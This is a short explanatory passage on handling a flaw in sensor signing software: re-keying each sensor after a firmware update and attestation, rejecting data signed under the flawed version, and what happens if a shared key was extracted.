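To repair the sensors, the factory updates each one, checks its attestation and gives it a new key and certificate. The server then rejects any new data signed under the flawed version. This is narrower than revoking a whole product line, since a sensor's data become acceptable again as soon as it runs the corrected software. PetaPixel similarly suggested that Nikon block signing on any camera without a specific firmware version. Until the team has trained a replacement, the restored June model should stay in use, and technicians should inspect any machines it wasn't trained on.

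If the sensors had all shared one key and someone had extracted it, updating the software would not stop the forgeries. The factory would have to give each sensor its own new key, if the hardware allowed it, and could rely only on readings that its server had received before the key could have been stolen.
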